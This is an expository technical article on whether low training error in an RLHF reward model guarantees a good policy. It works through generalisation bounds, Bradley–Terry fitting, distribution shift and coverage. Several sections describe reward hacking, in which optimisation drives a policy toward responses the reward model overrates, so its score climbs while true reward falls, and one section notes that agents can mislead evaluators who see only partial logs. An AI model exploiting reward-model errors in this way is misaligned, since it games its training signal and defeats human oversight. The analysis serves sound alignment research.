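# Does Low Training Error in a Learned Reward Model Guarantee a Good Policy?

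## What does low training error guarantee in supervised learning?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a number predicting how good people would find that response. Developers fit the reward model to a sample of human judgements, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022.

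Fitting the reward model is a form of supervised learning, which means learning a rule from labelled examples. A theorem of supervised learning states that a function that makes few errors on enough independent examples will probably make few errors on new examples from the same source. If the theorem also covered the language model trained against the reward model, a developer who saw low error in the reward model could trust that language model. Whether it does depends on a few assumptions and where the proof uses each of them. The proof is short enough to give in full.

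### Two kinds of loss

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, starts with the problem of predicting from a student's homework grades whether the student will pass the final exam. The data are last year's homework grades and exam results. One possible rule is to predict a pass for any student with more than 60 points. Any such rule is a function f from inputs x to predicted labels, and a loss ℓ measures how bad each prediction is. Here the loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, but everything below holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

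The empirical loss of f is its average loss on the n examples at hand:

L̂(f) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n examples.

The expected loss L(f) is the average of the same quantity over the distribution D from which the examples come. "Training error" is the empirical loss on the examples used to choose f. A school can calculate L̂(f) from its records, but it cares about L(f) because it wants to predict the results of next year's students.

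To connect the two, the theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects any other.

### One function, fixed in advance

Suppose somebody writes down a single function before looking at any data. With a loss of 0 or 1, its n losses are then like n flips of one biased coin, and L(f) is the bias. How far can the average of n flips stray from the bias? The usual tool is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. (It has aged well: Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding’s inequalities*, reports that nobody improved on the bounds in that paper until 1995.) For any ε > 0,

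P( |L̂(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof, as Seldin gives it, goes like this. Let Zᵢ be the amount by which the loss on example i falls short of L(f). Each Zᵢ averages zero and has a range of width 1. The sample makes f look better than it is, by ε or more, exactly when Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nε. Multiply both sides by some λ > 0 and exponentiate. The event is still the same event, but it now concerns a positive quantity, so Markov's inequality applies: a positive quantity reaches the level t with probability at most its average divided by t. Hence

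P( Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nε ) ≤ (the average of exp(λZ₁ + … + λZₙ)) / exp(λnε).

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and since the examples are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages. By another lemma of Hoeffding's, each of the n averages is at most exp(λ²/8). The bound is then exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument with the signs flipped bounds the probability that the sample makes f look worse than it is, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

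It is often handier to fix the probability of failure, δ, and solve for the gap:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap between training error and expected loss is at most 0.014 for at least 95% of samples. If f gets 10% of the examples wrong in one of those samples, its expected loss is between 8.6% and 11.4%.

### Why choosing the function changes things

In practice, training uses the data to choose the function, so Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied directly to the chosen function. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains why. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the function with the lowest empirical loss. That choice depends on all n examples, so the chosen function's losses on those examples are no longer independent of one another.

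Seldin compares selecting a function by its training error to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. A poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bull's-eye, but if enough poor archers shoot, one of them probably will hit it and be chosen. Similarly, if a million functions each guess yes or no at random on 20 examples, each has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right, but the chance that at least one does is about 61%. That function has zero training error but an expected loss of one half.

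A rich enough class of functions can make this failure certain. In another of Seldin's examples, there are 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an odd or an even day. The class contains every table that assigns "odd" or "even" to each ID number. For any sample of n students, some table fits perfectly. But at least half of the students are outside the sample, and for them the table is no better than a coin flip, so its expected loss is at least 1/4.

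### Many functions at once

The solution is to bound the gap for every function in the class at once, rather than only for the one that training picks. The bound then holds regardless of how the function is picked. This is called uniform convergence, and for a finite class F it takes one extra step.

For each function f in F, consider the bad event that its two losses differ by ε or more. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each f separately, because each was on the list before the data came in, and it gives every bad event a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances; this is the union bound. So the probability that any function in F has a gap of ε or more is at most

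|F| × 2 exp(−2nε²),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. Set this equal to δ and solve for ε. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ √( (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

With a million functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln|F| is 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7. Their sum, 17.5, divided by 20,000 is 0.000875, whose square root is 0.0296. So with probability at least 95%, all one million functions have expected losses within about 0.03 of their empirical losses. The margin for a single function was 0.014, so searching through a million candidates only about doubles it. A billion candidates would raise the margin to 0.035.

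*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on the logarithm of the class size rather than the size itself, so a larger class weakens it only slightly. This is because Hoeffding's probabilities shrink exponentially as the allowed gap grows. At a gap of 0.03, one function fails with a probability of about three in a hundred million, so the chance that any of a million functions fails is at most about 3%.

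The theorem also explains why picking the function with the lowest training error is a sensible thing to do. Call that function f̂, call the truly best function in the class f\*, and write ε for the uniform gap. Then

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε ≤ L̂(f\*) + ε ≤ L(f\*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the uniform bound, and the middle step uses the fact that f̂ has the lowest empirical loss. In the example, the chosen function's expected loss is within 0.06 of that of the best function available. Ideally, the same argument would apply to reward models and policies, so that a policy optimised for the estimated reward would fall short of the best policy by at most twice the estimation error.

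This guarantee formally applies to real neural networks, since a computer has finite memory and every class in use is therefore finite, but the numerical bound is weak at that scale. Sutherland works out the case of a 100-megabyte network. It has 800 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 800 million possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 555 million. To guarantee with a probability of only one half that training gets within 0.2 of the best network in the class, the bound requires about 28 billion examples. The requirement is this large partly because the union bound counts two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as two separate risks, even though their errors are almost the same. For the birthday tables, where |F| is 2 to the power of 2n, the margin never falls below 0.83 however large n becomes, which is almost useless for a loss that cannot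 exceed 1.

For very large or infinite classes, theorists replace the count |F| with a finer measure of how much choice the class allows. Vapnik–Chervonenkis analysis, for example, uses the number of distinct ways the class can label a finite sample. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the number of small balls needed to cover the class. PAC-Bayesian analysis uses the distance between a distribution over functions chosen after seeing the data and one fixed beforehand.

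Practitioners mostly avoid the problem by holding some examples back for testing. If the function is final before anyone looks at the test examples, the one-function bound applies, and 10,000 test examples give a margin of 0.014 however big the network is. If a team compares 20 models on the test set and keeps the best, it has selected from a class of 20, and the margin grows to 0.018. That increase is harmless, but reusing test data is a bigger problem when hundreds of groups tune their methods on one public dataset for years and publish the winners, because the class then contains everything that any of them tried. Seldin considers many popular public datasets heavily overfitted for this reason.

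### What exactly the guarantee covers

The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so unless the sample is an unlucky draw, every function's training error is close to its expected loss. This is true however the function is chosen, whether by gradient descent, by exhaustive search, or by deliberately picking the worst one in the class.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* defines a generalisation bound as one that holds for every distribution D. The guarantee therefore applies even if D is unknown, but only when the training sample and the expected loss refer to the same D.

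The guarantee also covers only the average loss over D. A function with an expected loss of 0.01 can be wrong on every input in some set, if that set makes up no more than 1% of D. This is rarely a problem in ordinary supervised learning, because those inputs come up at most 1% of the time.

The proof uses independence to replace the average of a product with a product of averages. Without independence that step is invalid, and Seldin notes that the average of some dependent samples never converges to the right value. Suppose, for example, that an annotator labels one item and a faulty script copies it 10,000 times. The formula with n = 10,000 still gives 0.014, but the file contains only one example's worth of information.

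The assumption that training and test examples share a distribution comes in before there is any inequality to prove. Hoeffding's inequality relates the average of the sample losses to the mean of the distribution they came from. That mean is the loss on new examples only if the new examples come from the same distribution. Otherwise the proof is still correct, but its conclusion is about the expected loss on the training distribution rather than the loss on new examples. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter, where its accuracy could drop dramatically even though both are in English.

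Writing L(f) with a single D for every f also assumes that using f does not change D. This assumption can fail. A program can learn from past data to predict congestion on a network link, but if the operator reroutes traffic based on the predictions, the congestion moves and the predictions become wrong. In such cases each function has its own distribution, D_f, which arises only once someone uses f. A sample from the old D, however large, contains no direct evidence about losses under D_f. Exam predictions don't have this problem unless someone acts on them, for example if a school uses them to decide who may sit the exam.

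### From a fitted function to a policy

In RLHF, the fitted function is only an intermediate step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure from a statistical perspective in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It begins with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and on demonstrations of good answers. Annotators then read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. The next stage fits a reward model r̂(x, y) to these comparisons. The model scores response y to prompt x, so that preferred responses tend to get higher scores than rejected ones. The final stage, policy optimisation, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its responses score highly under r̂.

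A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy, written π(y|x), where the situation x is the prompt and the action y is the response. In general, reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of actions, where each action changes the situation for the next. Work on RLHF often simplifies this to a single step, known as a contextual bandit, in which the policy receives a prompt, produces one complete response and gets a reward for it. The next prompt doesn't depend on the previous one. The discussion below assumes this one-step case by default.

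The true reward r\*(x, y) is the quantity that people actually want maximised. Measuring it everywhere is costly or impossible, which is why anyone bothers with r̂. Write J(π) for the average true reward when prompts come from their usual distribution and responses come from π. The regret of a policy π̂ is then

regret = (the highest J of any available policy) − J(π̂).

If the best available policy averages 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and training produces one that averages 0.7, the regret is 0.1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies the same idea to a single prompt. Given a base policy and an imperfect reward model with a known error, the goal is to produce a response with small regret under the true reward. Low regret is the counterpart of the supervised result that f̂ is within 2ε of f\*, and it is the natural meaning of "a good policy". Low error in r̂ is a different property,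 and a developer can measure that error without knowing the regret.

Two more definitions concern how far optimisation has moved the model. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which for a given prompt is

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

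The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose π produces only responses from a set to which the reference policy gives a total probability of 1%, and keeps their relative frequencies the same. Each response in the set is then 100 times more likely under π than under the reference policy, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence is infinite if π ever produces a response that the reference policy never would. The order of the two policies also matters. In the same example, KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because π gives zero probability to responses that the reference policy produces 99% of the time.

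Developers commonly penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in the training objective. In Liu and colleagues' version, the policy maximises its average score under r̂ minus τ times this divergence, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model r̂ and returns the one with the highest score. (Here n is the number of responses, not the number of examples as in the bounds above.) With n = 1, this is the same as the reference policy. With n = 100, the returned response is, on average, at about the 99th percentile of scores for the reference policy's responses. The responses that reach the user then follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, even though no parameter of the language model has changed.

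## Does the guarantee hold for the reward model itself?

The guarantee holds for the reward model as long as the comparisons are drawn independently from one source. Each example now consists of a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. The loss is 0 if the reward model scores the preferred response higher and 1 otherwise, so the finite-class bound applies unchanged.

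Developers rarely train on this loss directly because almost any small change in the parameters leaves it unchanged. Its gradient is therefore almost always zero, and gradient descent can't reduce it. Instead, they start from a model of how people choose between two options.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model in 1952. It supposes that every response has a score, and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

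P(y preferred to y′, given x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%.

Developers fit r̂ by minimising the log loss, which for one comparison is −ln σ(preferred score − rejected score). The loss is 0.69 if the two responses score equally, 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

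Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, and the log loss has no upper limit in general. But if the model's scores for two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than B, the loss lies in a range of width B, and every margin from the previous section is multiplied by B. For a million candidate reward models, 10,000 comparisons and B = 5, the margin grows from 0.03 to 0.15.

Suppose people prefer y to y′ with probability p and the reward model predicts q. The expected log loss on that pair is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. The excess over that minimum is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result for a whole dataset. The expected log loss is a constant plus a weighted average of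 these divergences, where each pair's weight is proportional to how often it comes up for comparison, so a pair that never comes up has zero weight. If some set of scores can reproduce the true preferences, the best fit therefore recovers them on the pairs that people compare.

The divergence is always at least 2(p − q)², so an expected log loss within 0.02 of the minimum means a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 in the predicted probabilities. With a million comparisons in the example above, the simple uniform bound only guarantees an error of at most 0.12. Sharper analyses give much tighter bounds when the class contains the true reward. For instance, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses a bound of order ln(|F|T/δ) on the sum of squared errors in the fitted reward differences over T comparisons. The average squared error per comparison then falls roughly as 1/T,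 rather than as 1/√T.

### What a held-out accuracy figure is worth

Testing a finished reward model on fresh comparisons gives sound evidence of its accuracy on new comparisons from the same source. If the model ranks 75% of 10,000 fresh comparisons correctly, the one-function bound implies, with 95% confidence, that this accuracy is between 73.6% and 76.4%.

An accuracy of 75% is better than it may look, because people also disagree with each other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If labellers judge independently, then at that rate of agreement even a predictor that used the true preference probabilities could get no more than about 84% of individual labels right.

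The "source" includes the annotators, the prompts and the system that wrote the responses. OpenAI's researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the labellers in the training set. Accuracy falls further when the dataset changes. Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models on 10,000 pairs each and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a public collection of general-purpose instructions and responses. Another reward model supplied the test labels. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2%, while the other three, trained on different public datasets, reached between 74.0% and 78.4%.

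### Only differences are learned

Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so the predicted preferences stay the same and no number of comparisons can reveal the change. More generally, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit any set of comparisons equally well, whatever the function c.

This turns out not to matter for choosing a response. The response with the highest score is the same with or without c(x), so best-of-n sampling returns the same answer. Regret is also unaffected, because the offset raises the value of every policy by the same amount. The KL-penalised objective takes one more line. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives its exact optimum as

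π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/τ ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The offset multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/τ), which cancels.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of ambiguity in general. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data, and whether that causes harm depends on how the reward is used. Here, for example, a higher raw score on one prompt than on another is not a sign of a better answer.

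The offset is harmless only if all the responses to a prompt share it. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D changes no prediction on the pairs the annotators saw, but it can change which of the four responses scores highest. This is why the error bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove has a measure of how well the comparisons connect the responses in its denominator. When each response has its own free score and the comparisons split into groups with no comparisons between them, that measure is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, which is a small case of the coverage problem.

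### Many responses to one prompt

Finding a good prompt and getting a labeller to read it takes effort, so it is efficient to collect several judgements at once. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are far from independent. If one response is terrible, it loses all eight of its comparisons, and the dataset records the same fact eight times. Shuffling all the comparisons together made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. Treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training item fixed this.

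The theory can likewise treat each prompt as one example, whose loss is the average over all its pairs. This loss still lies between 0 and 1, and the prompts are still independent, so Hoeffding's inequality holds with n equal to the number of prompts. InstructGPT's reward dataset had about 33,000 training prompts. A test set of that size would give one fixed reward model a margin of 0.0075. Treating 36 comparisons per prompt as independent would give a margin of 0.0012, which is six times too small.

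Counting only prompts is safe but pessimistic, since it gives no credit at all for the extra responses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out how much credit they deserve. In their setting there are m independent prompts and k responses to each, drawn independently from a reference policy, which makes n = mk labels. The labels are noisy numerical ratings rather than choices. They compare two ways of fitting a reward:

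- Pointwise regression fits each rating directly, by minimising the squared error.
- Pairwise regression fits the difference between two ratings of responses to the same prompt.

The true reward is f\*(x, y) + b(x), where f\* belongs to a finite class F and b is an arbitrary prompt-only offset. A prompt might be so easy that every answer gets a high rating, for example. Because offsets don't matter, the bounds measure error after subtracting from each function its average over the responses to a prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of pointwise regression is at most

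2ε₀ + [ (22M² + 4MR)/m + 18v/n ] × ln(|F|/δ),

and that of pairwise regression is at most

(8/3) × [ 7M²/m + (12v + 8MR)/n ] × ln(2|F|/δ).

M is the largest absolute value that any function in the class takes, R is the largest absolute value that a rating can take, and v bounds the variance of the labelling noise. ε₀ is the mean squared error of the best function in the class against the true reward, including its offset.

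The noise term v is divided by n in both bounds, so every label helps average it out. The M² term is divided by m because it comes from variation between prompts, and a thousandth response to an old prompt gives little information about how the model will do on a new one. The MR term depends on the scale of the ratings. Pairwise regression averages it over all n labels, while pointwise regression averages it only over prompts.

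Suppose M = 1, R = 10, v = 1 and δ = 0.05, with a million candidate functions, 10,000 prompts and 8 responses to each. The pairwise bound is then 0.086. Collecting 80 responses per prompt lowers it to 0.038, but no number of responses can lower it below 0.033 without new prompts. Using the same number of labels on ten times as many prompts, with 8 responses to each, lowers the bound to 0.0086.

The term 2ε₀ appears only in the pointwise bound, and more data does not shrink it. It can lead pointwise regression to favor the worse response. Suppose the true reward is 9 for response A and 8 for response B, and the class contains only two functions. One assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, which is the right order but far too low. The other assigns 5 to A and 6 to B. Pointwise regression selects the second function, because its ratings are closer to 9 and 8, and then recommends B. Pairwise regression fits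 only the difference between the ratings, so it selects the first function and recommends A.

For linear reward models, however, Lee and colleagues show that neither pairwise nor pointwise regression is always better. In their simulations, pointwise regression had lower regret when there was no offset and few comparisons involved responses of different quality. They also fitted linear rewards to a language model's internal representations of its responses to 800 prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models. Pairwise regression gave lower regret with 64 or more rated responses per prompt, and with 512 it cut regret by 10% to 24%. Lee and colleagues prove their theorems only for squared loss and leave the Bradley–Terry log loss to future work. The offset also cancels in the log loss, but the exact split between prompts and labels may differ.

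### Errors that more data leaves in place

Everything so far concerns sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. A reward model can also be wrong in ways that don't shrink.

One cause is a class of functions too small to represent the true preferences. No set of scores can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so it is off by 20 percentage points however many people vote. Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 16 items. When the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 with 128 comparisons to 0.028 with 131,072. When they didn't, it fell from 0.102 to 0.066. In the second case, the fitted scores were converging to the best Bradley–Terry approximation,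 which differs from the true preferences.

Disagreement between annotators can have a similar effect, even if each annotator is consistent. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a single Bradley–Terry reward then approximates the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen opponent. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats a random opponent 60% of the time, and B does so 70% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. Adding more annotators from the same population would not change this ranking.

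Systematic mistakes by labellers are worse in one respect, because a held-out test can't detect them. Random mistakes average out. But suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to enough of their choices will score the longer response 0.41 points higher, and more data will only make that estimate more precise. The held-out labels have the same bias, so a model that reproduces it will get a higher test accuracy than one that computes the true reward.

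Labellers can also misjudge an agent because they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a case in which people judge an agent from a log. An empty log could mean that the agent stopped at once, which is worth 0, or that its work went badly and left no trace. If the hidden failure is worth −6 and people who see an empty log give it a 20% chance, they assign the log an expected value of −1.2, which overrates the failure by 4.8 points. Asking more people with the same log and the same beliefs wouldn't correct this error.

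There is some evidence of such distortions in real reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests preference models on responses that isolate superficial features, and finds that the models disagree with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The paper traces the problem to the training data. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes locating the sources of labeling error by splitting the variation in labels into parts due to ambiguous items, individual annotators' habits and leftover noise. More labels of the same kind reliably reduce only the effect of the noise.

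### Same data, same loss, different reward model

A good fit to the training data also leaves open how a reward model will behave on other data. The best-studied case involves direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for r gives

r(x, y) = τ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + τ ln Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A developer can therefore put the first term into the Bradley–Terry log loss and train the language model π directly on the comparisons. Any model trained this way is also an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

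Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The two were about equal on new data from the training source, where the explicit model did better in 52% of experiments. When the prompts or responses came from a different source, the explicit model did better in over 90%. Across five combinations of training and test data, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

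A later study complicates that result. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types from the same six language models and averaged their accuracy:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
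| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths with different surface wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models handle new wording better than implicit models do, but not new subjects. Razin and colleagues explain the advantage on new wording by analyzing a single training step. In an explicit model with a fixed network underneath, training on one response changes another response's score according to how similar the network's internal representations of the two are, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which exact words the responses share, so raising the probability of one way to say yes can lower the probability of another.

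They tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Both types learned to rank four phrasings of agreement above four phrasings of disagreement and got every comparison right, including on new prompts. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. The RewardMATH results show the same thing on a more realistic task, where two reward models with 97% held-out accuracy ended up 47 points apart once the wording changed.

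## Which assumptions fail once a policy maximises the reward model?

The supervised theorem covers every function in a class under one distribution, whereas policy optimisation requires one function, the fitted reward model r̂, to be accurate under every distribution of responses that a policy can produce. Low error on labelled comparisons is evidence of accuracy only under the distribution those comparisons came from.

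### One function under many distributions

To see what is missing, try to repeat the argument that kept a fitted function within 2ε of the best one. Write Ĵ(π) for the average score that r̂ gives to the responses of a policy π, and J(π), as before, for their average true reward. (Prompt-only offsets again make no difference.) Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average score and π\* the policy with the highest average true reward. If Ĵ and J differed by at most ε for both of these policies, then

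J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π\*) − ε ≥ J(π\*) − 2ε,

and the regret would be at most 2ε. The middle step is safe, because training picked π̂ for its high score. The other two steps need evidence. For any policy,

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = the average of r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y) over π's own responses.

A test on fresh labelled data measures the reward model's error over the data distribution. The first step in the chain requires the error over responses from π̂, which didn't exist when the annotators labelled the data. The last step requires the error over responses from π\*, which nobody has.

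Only one direction of error matters at each step. The first step fails if r̂ overrates what π̂ produces, and the last fails if r̂ underrates what π\* would produce. A reward model can therefore be badly wrong about many responses without harming the policy, for instance by scoring terrible responses too low.

Nobody knows in advance which responses the optimised policy π̂ will produce, so a general guarantee has to cover every policy. Some policies always give the same response to a prompt, and their average error on that prompt is the error on that response. To be accurate under every policy, the reward model must therefore be accurate on every response, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average error.

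### The distribution moves during training

Supervised learning theory assumes stationarity, meaning that the data distribution stays the same throughout training and use, but in RLHF the distribution changes as soon as the policy is first updated.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the standard procedure, in which annotators compare responses from the reference policy. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges to the function in its class that best approximates people's preferences on those responses. After the policy is updated, its responses come from a slightly different distribution, and another function in the class may be the best approximation there. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and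 training.

Suppose summaries get better as they lengthen to 100 words and worse after that. The reference policy writes summaries of 40 to 80 words, and the reward model can only represent straight lines. The fitted line slopes upwards and is perfectly accurate on the labelled data. It stays accurate while training lengthens the summaries to 100 words. Beyond that, each extra word raises the score and lowers the true reward.

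This argument relies on the class being too small. If the class contained the true reward and the reference policy gave every response some probability, the same function would be the best fit under every policy, and training on unlimited data would recover it. Language models do give every response some probability, but real datasets are finite, and a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in them.

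Distributions also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when users start asking about a new product or a service opens in another country. This is known as concept drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a narrower case, in which using the model causes the change. In its example, a bank charges more interest to applicants whose estimated risk of default is high, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

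As in the earlier example of network congestion, each choice of the model's parameters θ brings about its own distribution D(θ). The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average loss of the model θ over D(θ).

Changing θ now changes both the loss on each example and the examples themselves. The usual response is to retrain on the data the last model produced, but this process may never converge. Suppose a model predicts the chance of a traffic jam, and drivers avoid the road whenever the prediction is 50% or more. If the model predicts a jam, the road stays clear, so the retrained model predicts no jam. Drivers then return and cause one, so the next model predicts a jam again.

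Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat stretches) and the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in θ. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A later paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), drops the condition on how the distribution responds and shows that any online learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero reaches a stable point.

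A stable point is a model that best fits the data it brings about, but it need not have the lowest performative risk. In one half of a symmetric example from Perdomo and colleagues' paper, with numbers filled in, a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 plus 0.2θ and a model predicts 0.5 plus θ. At θ = 0.25, the prediction and the true chance are both 0.75, so the model is stable, with an average squared loss of 0.1875. At θ = 0.33, the model predicts 0.83 and the true chance is 0.77. The prediction is wrong, but the loss falls to 0.1833 because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

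RLHF has the same structure. The reward model determines the policy, and the policy determines which responses the reward model scores next. But a small change in the scores can greatly change the distribution of responses. If two responses score 0.50 and 0.49, a policy that fully maximises the score always gives the first. Raising the second score by 0.02 makes it always give the second. With a KL penalty of coefficient τ, the same change only multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by exp(0.02/τ), or about 1.5 when τ is 0.05. A smaller τ makes the distribution more sensitive to changes in the scores.

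The direction of the shift matters even more than its size. Concept drift takes no account of where the reward model is wrong, so it may bring responses on which the model does better or responses on which it does worse. Policy optimisation moves probability towards high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Performative prediction in general lacks this feature. The bank's borrowers don't default in order to raise their risk scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating the subject as Goodhart's law under a new name. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

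### Rare responses become common

A reward model that rarely makes mistakes can still lead to a policy that is almost always wrong. The following example puts specific numbers into a simple model from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026).

The reference policy produces a good response with probability 0.999 and a bad one with probability 0.001. Good responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. Bad responses have a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them +0.5, an error of 1.5. The reward model still does very well on any ordinary test, because over the reference policy's responses its mean absolute error is only 0.001 × 1.5 = 0.0015 and its mean squared error is 0.001 × 1.5² = 0.00225.

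When we optimise against this reward model with a KL penalty, the best policy weights each of the reference policy's responses by exp(score/τ), as the previous section showed. If β = 1/τ, a larger β means stronger optimisation. At β = 10, the good responses keep their weight of 0.999, while the weight of the bad ones grows from 0.001 to 0.001 × exp(5) = 0.148. The bad ones then make up 0.148/1.147, or 12.9%, of the policy's responses.

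| Optimisation strength β | Bad responses | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.1% | 0.0005 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 12.9% | 0.065 | −0.129 |
| 20 | 95.7% | 0.478 | −0.957 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.5 | −1 |

The average score rises at every step while the average true reward falls. Without a penalty, the policy produces only bad responses, and the regret is 1, the largest possible in this example. The reward model has not changed, but the responses it gets wrong are now 1,000 times more common, so its mean absolute error has risen from 0.0015 to 1.5. (Guarantees that use density ratios work by limiting this multiplier.) If some outside change had only doubled the frequency of bad responses, the error would have risen to 0.003.

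This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which the labelled data includes the kinds of responses the policy ends up producing. Better average accuracy offers little protection. Bad responses make up half of the output when β reaches 2 × ln(999), or 13.8. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the mean squared error would fall a thousandfold, to about 0.000002. The β at which they make up half of the output would only double, to 27.6, because their relative weight grows exponentially with β.

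Best-of-n sampling runs into the same problem more slowly. It returns a bad response whenever at least one of the n candidates is bad, which happens 9.5% of the time with n = 100 and 63% with n = 1,000.

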